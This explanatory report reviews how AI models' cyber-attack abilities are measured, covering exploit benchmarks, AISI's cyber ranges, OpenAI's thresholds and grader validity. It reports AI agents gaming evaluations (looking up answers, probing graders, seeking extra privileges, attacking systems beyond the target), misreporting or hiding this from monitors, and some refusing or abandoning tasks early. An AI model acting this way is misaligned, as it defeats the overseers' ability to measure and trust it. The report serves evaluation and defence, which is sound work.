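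Lee and Brumley concluded in May that publicly available models could not yet reliably escape the V8 sandbox, but they expected this to change. By 1 September, GPT-6 Astra, which was close to release, could do so and had scored 100% on ExploitBench.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company was concerned that a model may have seen material about the test during training, so it built an internal version of the test with 20 high-severity V8 vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens. But the website noze, citing OpenAI, puts Astra's score at 39.0%.

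Fresh random values stop an agent from passing a test by copying a number from an old article, but an agent that remembers how a published exploit works can still write a program that calculates the right values each time. Lee and Brumley saw models using general techniques from their training rather than reproducing known exploits, but they do not claim to have ruled out memorisation in every case.

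Memory may not explain the whole drop from 100% to 39%. The newer bugs may be harder, because V8's developers keep adding defences and OpenAI chose only high-severity flaws. The scoring may also differ. Since 39% of 20 is 7.8, the figure is presumably an average over repeated attempts, which is stricter than counting a bug as solved if any attempt succeeds.

A 39% rate is still high for bugs at most a few months old, and it is close to the 44% that Mythos Preview achieved in May on older bugs with three attempts at each. During the test on recent bugs, Astra also discovered two previously unknown vulnerabilities and used them in an exploit chain.

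### Flags and simulated money

Cheng and colleagues also report Mythos Preview's results on *ExploitGym*, which gives no partial credit. With a two-hour limit and mitigations off, the model succeeded on 157 of the 898 tasks (17%) through the intended vulnerability. It captured 226 flags (25%) in total, including those reached by other routes. The corresponding figures for Opus 4.6 were 15 and 36.

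These totals cover a wider range of software than ExploitBench does, including the Linux kernel, but they do not show how close the model came on the other 672 tasks. It might have been one step short on many of them, so a small improvement in a later model could sharply raise the total. According to noze, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 42.4% on *ExploitGym*, though different time limits or mitigations could account for part of that increase.

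In another test, Cheng and colleagues scored agents by the value of what they took in local simulations of attacks on 12 smart contracts (programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer funds). Real attackers exploited these contracts in 2026. With eight attempts at each contract, Mythos Preview took $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model.

Scoring by value makes sense for estimating losses, but a few high-value contracts can dominate the total. The 75% difference in money arose mainly because Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12 contracts, though the runner-up may have missed only one.

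### What counted as the start in Zero Energy

The steps in The Last Ones follow a route that AISI planned. Zero Energy, the range that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra crossed, has no planted route, so an agent can't succeed there by retracing the designers' path. But evaluators also have no fixed list of steps to give partial credit for.

The range represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI built the range with the US security company SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, with automated protection on its computers. An agent starts on a connected machine with no account on the company's systems. To succeed, it must obtain a secret belonging to the research section's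 administrator account. AISI gave the agents this goal and no further guidance.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Leaving out the interrupted run is fair if the agent did not cause the problem, and counting it as a failure would give GPT-6 Astra a 92% success rate. A model that fails up to about one time in five could plausibly succeed in 12 straight runs, so GPT-6.2 Astra's result doesn't prove that it is perfectly reliable.

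The five-hour figure in Constantin's (2026) headline, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, presumably refers to the fastest run. Zorz gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The setup error that gave the models a head start was a mistake in the router's configuration, which let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. The runs can reasonably be described as end-to-end attacks on the network as it actually stood, because real networks contain configuration mistakes and attackers who find them will use them. But AISI had designed the outer machines as an obstacle, and the models could bypass it, so the runs don't show that either model could have completed the attack if the router had been configured as planned.

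The chance of completing the intended chain is

P(intended chain) = P(outer machines) × P(the rest | outer machines)

The runs don't measure the first factor. They don't quite measure the second either, because an attacker who had broken into an outer machine would continue from there, possibly with different access. The retailer's tester made a similar mistake by checking a link with the wrong account. But AISI disclosed the problem, so readers can limit the claim to an attacker who can already reach the internal services.

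The result is still strong given that starting point. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the same range and failed every time, so the extra access did not make the task easy. According to Zorz, the two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools.

With no defenders present, a model could keep whatever it had gained until the end of the run. A security team might have closed an account or disconnected a machine halfway through. Completing every step under these conditions shows that the steps work together, but not that an attacker would have time to complete them.

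Speed would matter much more with defenders present. Suppose, for illustration, that a security team had a 5% chance each hour of detecting the intruder and ending the attack. A 15.4-hour run would have about a 45% chance of going undetected (0.95^15.4), compared with about 11% for a 42.6-hour run. Under these conditions, the faster model would succeed about four times as often. A model that had evidence that it was being monitored might also act more cautiously and take longer.

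Other differences from a real company affect the difficulty in both directions. AISI turned off one Windows defence because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards, both of which may have made the attack easier. But the network had no careless employees or forgotten old systems, which often give intruders an easy way in. It also had no cloud services, which most organisations now depend on. The result therefore doesn't translate directly into a success rate against ordinary companies.

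### Single skills and full scenarios

Testing skills separately is easier than running a whole attack, but it may not predict whether an agent can complete one. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the offensive abilities of AI models, allows a comparison because Irregular worked with OpenAI and used both short tasks and full scenarios.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
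|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation (short tasks) | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (short tasks) | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection (short tasks) | 51% | 52% |
| Full scenarios | 27% | 59% |

The scores on short tasks rose by 6, 15 and 1 percentage points, while the success rate on full scenarios more than doubled. Multiplying the three short-task scores doesn't predict the full-scenario rate. It gives 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is too high, and 52% for Astra, which is too low. This is because a scenario may need one skill many times and another not at all, and an agent may fail a step and then recover.

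Because the chances multiply, a small improvement at each step can also have a large effect on a long chain. Over 20 steps, raising the chance of passing each one from 94% to 97% raises the completion rate from about 29% to 54%. An evaluator who tested only individual steps might barely notice the improvement. The full scenarios also test planning and recovery from failure, and Astra may have improved at those.

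AISI's figures show a similar contrast. GPT-5.5 had a 100% success rate on five of AISI's six longest self-contained tasks, each of which AISI estimates would take an expert at least eight hours. Yet it finished The Last Ones, a network attack, in only 3 of 10 attempts. The comparison isn't exact, because the network attack is longer and the tests had different token limits, but high scores on separate tasks did not ensure success on the chain.

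Irregular also reports that Astra solved nine of its ten scenarios at least once. This is consistent with the 59% average because Astra can solve a scenario on some attempts and fail it on others. If every scenario had the same number of runs, Astra averaged about 66% on those nine. The count of nine is more useful for judging whether the model can ever do something, while the 59% average is better for estimating the outcome of a single attempt.

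On a third test, which uses real software and devices with no planted flaws, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's success rates were 63% on the easy challenges, 30% on the medium ones and 39% on the hard ones, and it solved none at the top level. Because Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, Irregular's predicted difficulty only roughly matched its results.

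One of these successes fully achieved its assigned goal but would be only part of a realistic attack. Astra found a new flaw in a browser's JavaScript engine and used it to run code inside the affected process. Irregular had switched off the sandbox around web content, and says a full attack on an ordinary browser would need another flaw to escape the sandbox. In a different challenge, Astra exploited an unknown flaw in a widely used database system. An attacker who could reach such a server over the network could run commands on it, which would be serious without any further link in the chain.

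### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI bases its highest cybersecurity rating on what a model can complete. *Path to Astra* gives two conditions, either of which is enough. The first, described earlier, concerns building zero-day exploits without human intervention. The second is the ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

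Partial progress satisfies neither condition, even if a model reliably gets nine-tenths of the way through an attack. Both conditions depend on whether a model can complete such attacks, not how often it does, so one that succeeds in four attempts out of ten could still qualify.

OpenAI used benchmarks and expert-led tests to decide that Astra met the threshold. In those tests, Astra built a complete exploit chain against a hardened browser. When the browser opened a file, the chain escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. Astra also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

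These results are stronger than Irregular's browser exploit, which left out the sandbox. Irregular also concluded that the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two companies may have used different targets or meant different things by "hardened". The experts who led OpenAI's tests may also have improved the model's results by choosing where it should look or how long it should continue.

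That possibility matters because the threshold's wording is "without human intervention", while OpenAI's summary of its decision uses "without a person guiding each step". If an expert chose a promising component and then left the model alone, the resulting exploit would fit the summary's wording but arguably not the threshold's. An evaluator would need a record of what the experts contributed to each chain to settle the question.

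Zero Energy, which AISI reported three months after OpenAI's decision, comes closer to meeting the second condition. The models received only a goal, worked without human help and developed their own methods. The remaining doubt is whether the network, which had a misconfigured router and no active defenders, counts as a hardened target.

The difficulty of the target also separates a Critical rating from High, the level below it. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High even though the model completed more than a quarter of Irregular's full scenarios and 34 of Irregular's challenges on real systems. Completing some attacks from start to finish was therefore not enough for a Critical rating.

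## Reaching the goal by a route other than the claimed one

An agent can complete an attack without using the chain it claims to have used, or the one its evaluator had in mind. A working chain yields the secret value at its end, but the agent can also get that value in other ways, so a correct value doesn't show that the agent used the chain.

Suppose one customer's invoice in the online shop from the earlier example contains a secret value. An agent reports the correct value and says it retrieved it through the missing ownership check. The report could still be wrong in three ways.

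| What happened | In the shop's case | What the shop learns |
|---|---|---|
| The agent used another real vulnerability | It got in through an outdated administrator page | There is a second hole to close, and nobody has yet shown that the first is exploitable |
| The agent looked up the answer | It found the value in a leftover file from the test's set-up | Nothing about the shop's security |
| The agent satisfied the scoring without a breach | The test only looked for the invoice's number in a log, and an ordinary request put it there | The test is faulty |

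The first case still matters to a defender, because someone did get in. If the shop repairs the ownership check and runs the agent's attack again, the attack will still work, and the staff may wrongly conclude that their repair failed. All three cases would mislead an evaluator who wanted to know whether the model could exploit the missing ownership check.

### Flags captured through another flaw

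*ExploitGym* reports the largest count of the first case. Of its 898 tasks, 520 come from ordinary open-source programs, 185 from V8 and 193 from the Linux kernel. The agent receives the source code, a description of one flaw and an input that triggers it, and must turn these into an exploit that runs unauthorised code. The test system generates a new flag each time and puts it where only such code can reach it.

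Wang and colleagues call capturing the flag "necessary but not sufficient". As mentioned earlier, an AI judge must also rule that the exploit used the assigned flaw. A run also fails if the agent reproduced a known public exploit. These were the results with a two-hour limit and mitigations off:

| Model | Flags captured | Through the intended flaw | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69% |
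| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 67% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 78% |

When GPT-5.5 captured a flag, the chance that it had used the intended flaw was therefore

P(intended flaw | flag) = 120/210 ≈ 57%

which is not much better than a coin toss. Counting flags alone would also distort comparisons between models. Mythos Preview captured only 8% more flags than GPT-5.5 but exploited 31% more of the intended flaws.

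Wang and colleagues found two patterns in the transcripts. Usually the agent noticed a more powerful flaw near the assigned one while studying it, and switched. Less often, it decided that the assigned flaw was not exploitable and looked for a completely different route by reading other parts of the code or, in a few instances, by fuzzing. It may sometimes have been right to give up on the assigned flaw. Not every case in the benchmark has a known exploit, and some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's conditions, in which case the agent could only get the flag by another route.

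The researchers regard the extra captures as an important sign of skill. They still use the intended flaw as their main measure, partly because it makes comparisons between agents fairer, and partly because defenders assessing how serious a particular flaw is need results for that flaw specifically.

Differences in prompting may explain some of the variation, since extra instructions could affect how readily an agent abandons its assigned flaw. Wang and colleagues write that Mythos Preview received an additional file of instructions, while Cheng and colleagues write that all models ran with identical prompts.

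### How accurate the AI judges were

Two AI judges, one running on GPT-5.5 and the other on Claude Opus 4.6, normally decide whether each captured flag was obtained through the intended flaw. To test them, two of the researchers independently examined 59 runs that had captured a flag, then resolved their disagreements. They excluded one run because neither could decide about it. Of the remaining 58 runs, 30 had used the intended flaw and 28 had not. The GPT-5.5 judge agreed with the researchers on all 58 and the Claude judge on 56. In both of its mistakes, the Claude judge accepted an exploit of an unrelated bug as an exploit of the intended one.

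When the two judges agree, their verdict stands, and human reviewers decide the remaining cases. The judges agreed on 294 of 313 captured flags (94%), leaving 19 for the reviewers. If both judges make the same mistake, nobody reviews the case. The judges made no shared mistakes in the 58 test runs, but a sample of that size can't rule out a shared-error rate of up to about 5%.

The 313 flags exclude those of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. Anthropic ran those two models' trials, and only the Claude judge scored them. Mythos Preview's total of 157 therefore depends on the less accurate judge, and for Opus 4.6 the judge was the same model as the agent. If the judge wrongly accepts 2 of every 28 exploits of unrelated bugs, about five of the 157 are mistakes. Because 28 is a small sample, the true number could plausibly be from one to about twenty. Mythos Preview would still be ahead of GPT-5.5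 with twenty mistakes.

### Grading without an AI judge

Lee and Brumley argue against using AI judges for any grading because a judge brings its own bias and inaccuracy. *ExploitBench*'s grader always gives the same result for the same program and random seed, whereas an AI judge may give different results even at its least random settings. Reliable grading matters more when developers also use a benchmark to train agents, because a wrong verdict then rewards the wrong behaviour.

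Apart from the fixed memory addresses mentioned earlier, the audit of 615 runs turned up 19 serious findings of agents probing this grader or seeking extra rights on the test machine, and two of agents trying to write outside their permitted folder. None of these attempts earned credit. Lee and Brumley had already closed two shortcuts in early prototypes, one that let an agent read the grader's secret values and one that let it fake a crash.

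But this kind of grader doesn't determine which flaw the agent exploited. *ExploitGym* also checks its flags automatically, and uses an AI judge only to decide this. *ExploitBench* checks its upper levels, from primitives to running code, on the vulnerable version of V8, where a different flaw could produce the same effects. This is a practical concern because GPT-6 Astra used two unknown vulnerabilities in OpenAI's updated version of the test. If those runs earned credit, the score includes some exploits of flaws that were not on the list.

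A tester could partly close this gap by also running the finished exploit on the repaired version. If it still works there, it doesn't depend on the listed flaw. If it fails, that is weaker evidence that it does depend on the flaw, because exploits often rely on details of one build.

Lee and Brumley concede that *ExploitGym*'s flag is better for counting the bugs that lead to any form of code execution. It works for any kind of software, while their own final check relies on a peculiarity of V8. Their check also rejects exploits that finish by starting an existing helper program, which is how agents in *ExploitGym* read the flag.

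### What CAISI found in its old transcripts

In late 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, built an AI tool to search the transcripts of its past evaluations for the other two cases. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, sort the results into two categories. In "solution contamination", the agent obtains information that improperly reveals the answer. In "grader gaming", it exploits a gap in the automatic scoring to get a high score without doing the intended task. The second category is broader than satisfying the scoring without a breach, because it would also include an agent that caused the required effect through some other real vulnerability.

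An agent can look some things up without contaminating the test. Real attackers read documentation and published research, and CAISI counts information as contamination only if it goes beyond what the test's designers intended and what an agent would have in the situation the test imitates. A website that shows the flag from an old competition counts as contamination, because no real target has its secret published in a walkthrough.

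CAISI found this on Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from past capture-the-flag competitions. Three attempts by GPT-5 and one by o3, an older OpenAI model, succeeded because the model found the answer online. These four attempts made up 0.3% of the logs. Agents had also once found an answer in a configuration file that CAISI had left accessible to them.

The rate was much higher on CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known flaws in web applications. In at least 4.8% of the logs, the agent succeeded by overwhelming the target server with a generic denial-of-service attack. The server stopped responding, as the task required, but the attack didn't use the flaw being tested.

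The 4.8% is a share of all runs, including failures. If agents had succeeded in 20% of their runs, for example, almost a quarter of the successes would have been of this kind. But this version had only 15 tasks, and several models exploited the same loopholes in the same few tasks. If each task had the same number of runs, one faulty task that agents passed this way in every run would alone produce a rate of 6.7%. The figure is therefore better evidence about the benchmark than about how inclined the models are to cheat.

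Failed attempts were far more common. All 14 models that CAISI checked for flag-guessing guessed on at least one Cybench task, and some guessed in most of their attempts, but no guess was right. People checked every successful case that CAISI reported, but the tool may have missed others, so the percentages are lower bounds.

Some of the agents had broken no stated rule. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that CAISI's prompts had not forbidden agents to use Cybench answers or required them to exploit the specified flaw on CVE-Bench. Under a new rule, an agent fails if it causes the required effect without exploiting that flaw. CAISI also limits internet access in its cyber tests to installing software packages and visiting approved sites.

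CAISI's advice on reviewing transcripts would also help someone checking a single chain. CAISI started with overzealous AI reviewers that flagged any internet search or any success that differed from the expected solution, then had people remove the false alarms. It combined the verdicts of several reviewer models, and their disagreements often revealed an unclear rule. The reviewers were much more reliable when given the intended solution. A maintainer who receives a new exploit chain has no such solution, but can compare the transcript with the chain the report describes.

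### The repairs to CVE-Bench

The people who created CVE-Bench found loopholes in the public version too. Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, in *CVE-Bench v2.0*, describe two conditions that a benchmark for agents has to meet:

the grader reports success ⇔ the agent completed the task ⇔ the agent has the skill

where ⇔ means "if and only if". They call the first equivalence outcome validity and the second task validity. A loophole breaks one of them.

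The first big repair followed a suspiciously good result. An agent based on GPT-4o, by then a fairly weak model, kept solving a complex task in which it had to make a web application contact a forbidden server. The grader checked only whether anything had contacted the server, and the agent had done so itself. The server now accepts traffic only from the web application. This change affected three tasks, and agents' success rates fell by up to 10%.

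The second repair concerned attacks that extract information from a database. The old grader searched the database's log for a sign of one type of attack, but the sign could appear in part of a query that the database never ran. Agents now must retrieve data from a particular place in the database. Nine tasks changed, and success rates fell by up to 32.5%. The two repairs covered 12 tasks in a benchmark that had 40 when *ExploitGym* was published.

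The smaller repairs included fixing two tasks that counted a failed login as a success and another that left an administrator's page open to anyone. The system now generates secret values at runtime, because a future model might have learned the old fixed values in training. One application had several flaws in the same version, so Zhu and colleagues restricted its functions differently in each task to keep the flaws separate. This reduces the need for a judge to decide which flaw the agent used, but makes the target less like the software people run.

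Repairs like these close only the loopholes someone has noticed. In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) argue that the problem is especially serious in security because an agent can use the skill being tested to defeat the test. They conclude that the test environment must be more secure than the target. If the target is a carefully reviewed cryptographic library and the test runs on an average Linux system, the agent may find it easier to break out of its container than to find a flaw in the library.

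They recommend separating the agent from the answers by technical means instead of trusting it to behave. Because no separation is perfect, they also suggest planting canaries, which are random values placed where an honest agent has no reason to look. If a canary appears in the agent's work, the agent has been somewhere off limits, and nobody should trust its score. Evaluators could also give an agent a budget of, say, $10,000 to attack the benchmark on purpose. If the attack fails and honest agents solve the tasks for less, the honest agents' results are more likely to reflect real skill.

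A grader can be wrong even when no one has cheated. In another of their examples, an agent writes its own program to test the target. That program has a bug and crashes, and the grader credits the agent with finding a vulnerability in the target.

### Asking the model and reading its reasoning

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how often models try such shortcuts. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope, or against its rules, that aims to reach the goal by a shortcut. The models were looking for flags in simulated systems, and nobody had prompted them to cheat. AISI used an AI monitor to check the full record of reasoning and actions from each run. It refined the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cheating that people had already identified to estimate how much it missed.

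All five models tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts: 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Mythos Preview. If every model had about 475 runs, the difference between the highest and lowest rates is probably real, but the differences among the three OpenAI models could be due to chance.

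These rates are not comparable with CAISI's, because they count attempts and CAISI's count successes. They are also lower bounds, since the monitor may have missed some attempts. AISI says it manually reviews the transcripts behind all its published capability results and that, as far as it knows, no model has cheated successfully in any of them.

Models took shortcuts by searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target, or probing the evaluation software to see whether it would leak the answer. AISI found no clear relation between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and thinks the details of training matter a great deal.

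AISI tried the easiest way to detect cheating, which is to ask the model, and found that models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done. They described it as wrong less than half the time. Even when they described the action accurately, they often said that the rules allowed it, which AISI thinks may sometimes have been a genuine misunderstanding. Asking is therefore useful when a model confesses, but a denial is only weak evidence that it didn't cheat.

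Reading the model's written reasoning didn't work reliably either. Opus 4.7 controls how much reasoning it writes, and in 87% of its cheating cases it wrote none for the action in question. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of anything unauthorised in 40% of cases. Some models wrote about whether an action would be cheating, then took it anyway. By The Decoder's account, GPT-5.6 Sol once wrote that one action might break the rules, then took a different prohibited one. The record of the agent's actions is better evidence than either source because it exists whether or not the model wrote down its reasoning.

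The rate also depends on the task. In AISI's most extreme case, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. AISI had accidentally made that model's task impossible. OpenAI later built a test that gives models difficult or impossible tasks and records whether they go beyond the authorised target. Without OpenAI's product safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did.

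Astra's result of zero is encouraging, but OpenAI found its written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had also warned in June that if future models showed much less bad behaviour, they might have learned to avoid detection. An attack on a second system is still harder to hide than reasoning, provided that the evaluators log the agent's connections and do not rely on what it writes.

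### One model, three estimates

METR gave that warning in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced no usable result because of cheating. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, in hours of skilled human work. The tasks involve software rather than hacking, but the agents used similar shortcuts, such as extracting hidden information about the tests or the expected answer. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up, and the time horizon estimate depended on how METR counted the runs with cheating.

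| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure |

Each treatment makes an assumption about what the model would have done without the shortcut. Counting the runs as failures assumes that it would never have solved those tasks honestly, which probably underestimates it, while counting them as successes assumes that it always would have. Discarding them assumes that the tasks on which it cheated were no harder or easier than the rest. Discarding them also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model, which is why the interval is so wide.

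METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. An evaluator of exploit chains also has to choose how to count successes by an unintended route. *ExploitGym*'s main results count the 69 flags that Mythos Preview captured through other flaws as failures, although the model might have exploited some of the intended flaws if the easier ones had not been there.

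### How CyberBinGym audits its flags

The benchmark *CyberBinGym* combines several of these safeguards. It tests whether an agent can use a security update to work out how to attack machines that have not installed it. The agent receives compiled versions of a program from before and after the fix, with no source code or description of the flaw. The 100 tasks come from 53 open-source projects.

*CYBERBINGYM* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) scores two results separately. For the first, the agent submits an input that must pass a before-and-after test like the one in *CyberGym*, run on separate copies the agent can't access. For the second, the agent must break into another machine running the old version and bring back a flag.

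The check on the flag has three parts:

1. Each task has a fresh random flag on the target machine, so an agent can't know it in advance. A filter limits the agent's internet access to a few services, such as software repositories.
2. The scorer compares the submitted value with the real one.
3. If they match, a person goes through the transcript to see how the agent got the flag. The agent receives no credit if it reached into the test environment directly, or used a feature of the program that is supposed to run commands.

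The last rule excludes cases where an agent runs a command in a program that lets its users run commands by design. The result would otherwise look like a perfect exploit, but the agent has found no flaw.

The strongest agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6, triggered the target flaw in 88 tasks and captured an audited flag in 20. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 triggered the flaw in 85 tasks and captured a flag in six, while Kimi Code with Kimi K3 triggered it in 64 and captured none. When the researchers rebuilt the 20 targets Codex had exploited with standard mitigations, Codex succeeded on only two.

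A person can read the transcripts of 26 successes, but doing the same for the hundreds of flags in *ExploitGym* would take much longer. The human auditors also apply a looser rule than *ExploitGym*'s judges. They check that the agent really broke in, but not that it used the flaw the update repaired. In at least four of the 26 successes, Codex decided that the repaired flaw was too weak and looked for a different one to exploit. The claim in the paper's abstract that Codex recovers the target vulnerability in 88% of tasks "and exploits it in 20%" is therefore slightly too strong.

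The researchers also examined how the update contributed to each of the 26 successes. In 17, differences between the two versions directly revealed the flaw that the agent exploited. In seven, the differences influenced the search without revealing that flaw, and in two the transcript showed no clear connection.

A transcript can show that an agent looked at the update before it succeeded, but not that the agent would have failed without it. Wijayadi and colleagues therefore gave Codex 20 of the tasks again without the repaired version. It captured flags in two of them, compared with five when it had both versions. A difference of three tasks could easily be due to chance, but Codex also triggered the flaw in fewer tasks, 55% compared with 90%.

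## Reproducing a chain in an isolated copy of the system

Researchers prepare a benchmark's targets in advance, but a defender who receives a proposed chain needs to know whether it works on one particular system. Running the chain on the live system could crash it or leak its data, so defenders usually build a copy in a sandbox and run the chain there.

The copy must resemble the real system closely enough for the result to apply there too. It must also keep whatever runs inside it from reaching other systems, since that may be an attack program that a stranger wrote or an AI agent that will improvise.

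Faithfulness and isolation conflict wherever the real system connects to something outside itself. If the online shop from the earlier example checks payments with a bank's server, a faithful copy would too, and an attack on the copy could reach the bank. Real customer records and passwords would also make the copy more faithful, but an agent that found a real password could use it on the live system. Small traces can also reveal a lot. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent inside one of its sandboxes had identified the organisation by name, inferred who a human operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

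Testers can ease the conflict with stand-ins, such as a fake payment server inside the sandbox, invented customers, and passwords that work nowhere else. But each stand-in makes the copy differ from the original, so they have to check whether any link in the chain depends on that difference.

### What the copy has to match

A mismatch can cause an error in either direction.

| What must match | A false chain may seem to work if | A real chain may seem to fail if |
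|---|---|---|
| Version | The copy has an old flaw that the live system no longer has | The copy already has the repair |
| Configuration | Somebody turned on a risky option to get the test running | The copy uses default settings and the live system doesn't |
| Accounts | The test account has rights the attacker would lack | The test account lacks a right that ordinary staff have |
| Data | Testers left a password where no real one exists | The file with the needed password exists only on the live system |
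| Network reach | Every machine in the copy can connect to every other | The copy lacks a connection or outside service that the chain uses |
| Mitigations | They are off in the copy and on in the live system | They are on in the copy and off in the live system |

The version number alone may not be enough to confirm the first row, because vendors sometimes patch old releases. A tester should also check that the flawed code is present. The accounts row needs checking even when the copy is perfect, because the retailer's tester, who tried link 3 with an account that could edit jobs, would have got the same false result in an exact replica of the network.

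An attack may change a setting or leave a file behind, and the next attempt may succeed only because of that change. To avoid this, testers save a snapshot of the copy and restore it before each attempt.

Defenders and their alarms are harder to copy. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, AISI warned that its cyber ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts. It therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems.

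### The same exploits with standard defences on

*ExploitGym* shows how much a mismatch in mitigations can matter. Wang and colleagues took every task that an agent had solved with standard mitigations off and reran it with them on.

| Model | Solved with mitigations off | Solved again with mitigations on | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 18% |
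| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 6% |
| Four other models together | 38 | 0 | 0% |

If a defender's copy had the mitigations off while the live system had them on, an exploit that worked in the copy would therefore often fail on the live system. The share of successes that carry over also depends on the software. Mythos Preview succeeded again on 17 of 38 tasks in V8 (45%) but on 25 of 107 in ordinary programs (23%). GPT-5.5 did best on the Linux kernel, with 8 of 22 (36%). A defender therefore can't assume the same carry-over rate for every exploit developed with the mitigations off.

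The mitigations probably explain only part of the fall. Agents sometimes fail to repeat a success even when nothing has changed, and Wang and colleagues do not report rerunning the same tasks with the mitigations still off. In ExploitBench, a model that could exploit a bug typically did so in about two of three runs. If that held here, Mythos Preview would have repeated about 105 of its 157 successes without any mitigations, and the mitigations would account only for the fall from 105 to 45.

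The figure of 45 may also understate what the model can do against defended software, because the researchers did not retry the 741 tasks it had failed with the mitigations off. It might have solved a few of those on a second attempt. All the models in the table predate GPT-6 Astra, so the same mitigations may now stop a smaller share of attacks.

### Why a failed attempt is weak evidence

Mythos Preview failed on 112 tasks when the mitigations were on. This doesn't prove that the mitigations made those flaws safe, because an attempt can fail for reasons unrelated to the target.

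Time is one such reason. When Wang and colleagues extended the limit from two hours to six, Mythos Preview kept finding new exploits without levelling off. Across all their experiments, including the longer ones, the agents exploited 239 of the flaws. The best two-hour result was 157, so even the strongest agent missed at least 82 flaws that other runs showed were exploitable. In the two-hour runs, GPT-5.5 exploited 26 flaws that no other model did.

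Some agents stopped early or refused tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 often concluded early that a flaw was not exploitable. It spent an average of 14 minutes on each task and solved seven, while the older Opus 4.6 spent 67 minutes and solved 15. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds and GLM-5.1 refused 23. When the researchers turned OpenAI's default safety filters back on, the filters blocked every attempt by GPT-5.5, 88% of them before it had taken any action. A maintainer who tests a report with an ordinary GPT-5.5 account may therefore see the attempt fail whether or not the software is vulnerable.

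A short calculation shows how little one failure may prove. Suppose a maintainer thinks that a report has an even chance of being right, and that nobody could reproduce a flaw that doesn't exist. If the method succeeds on a share r of real flaws, then after one failure

P(real | failure) = (1 − r) / (2 − r)

CVE-Genie, which rebuilds vulnerable software automatically, reproduced 51% of the flaws it attempted. At that rate, a failed attempt lowers the chance that a flaw is real only from 50% to 33%. If the method worked on 90% of real flaws, a failure would lower it to 9%. Repeated attempts in the same copy add less evidence than independent ones would, because a wrong setting will affect all of them.

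When a chain fails in the copy, testers can check the copy by running an attack that is known to succeed on the real version. If that attack also fails, the copy is probably wrong. Evaluators do this by confirming that a task has a working solution before they give it to an agent, and AISI lists this check among the good practices that its Inspect Cyber software promotes.

The strongest evidence against a chain is a specific precondition that doesn't hold. In the retailer's case, the tester could log in with the password from link 1 and find that the account doesn't have permission to edit jobs. That would rule out the proposed chain, but not a different chain that gets the permission another way. Ten failed attempts by an agent would be weaker evidence, because the agent might just be poor at the task.

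### Copies made of several machines

A copy may need more than one machine even for a single flaw. If a program misbehaves when it receives data from a malicious server, for instance, the tester needs both the program and a server. Lotfi, Katsis and Bertino (2025), in *Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification*, used language models to build such copies from public descriptions of known vulnerabilities. Each machine was a container, a lightweight isolated environment that holds a program and what it needs to run. The system worked in four steps:

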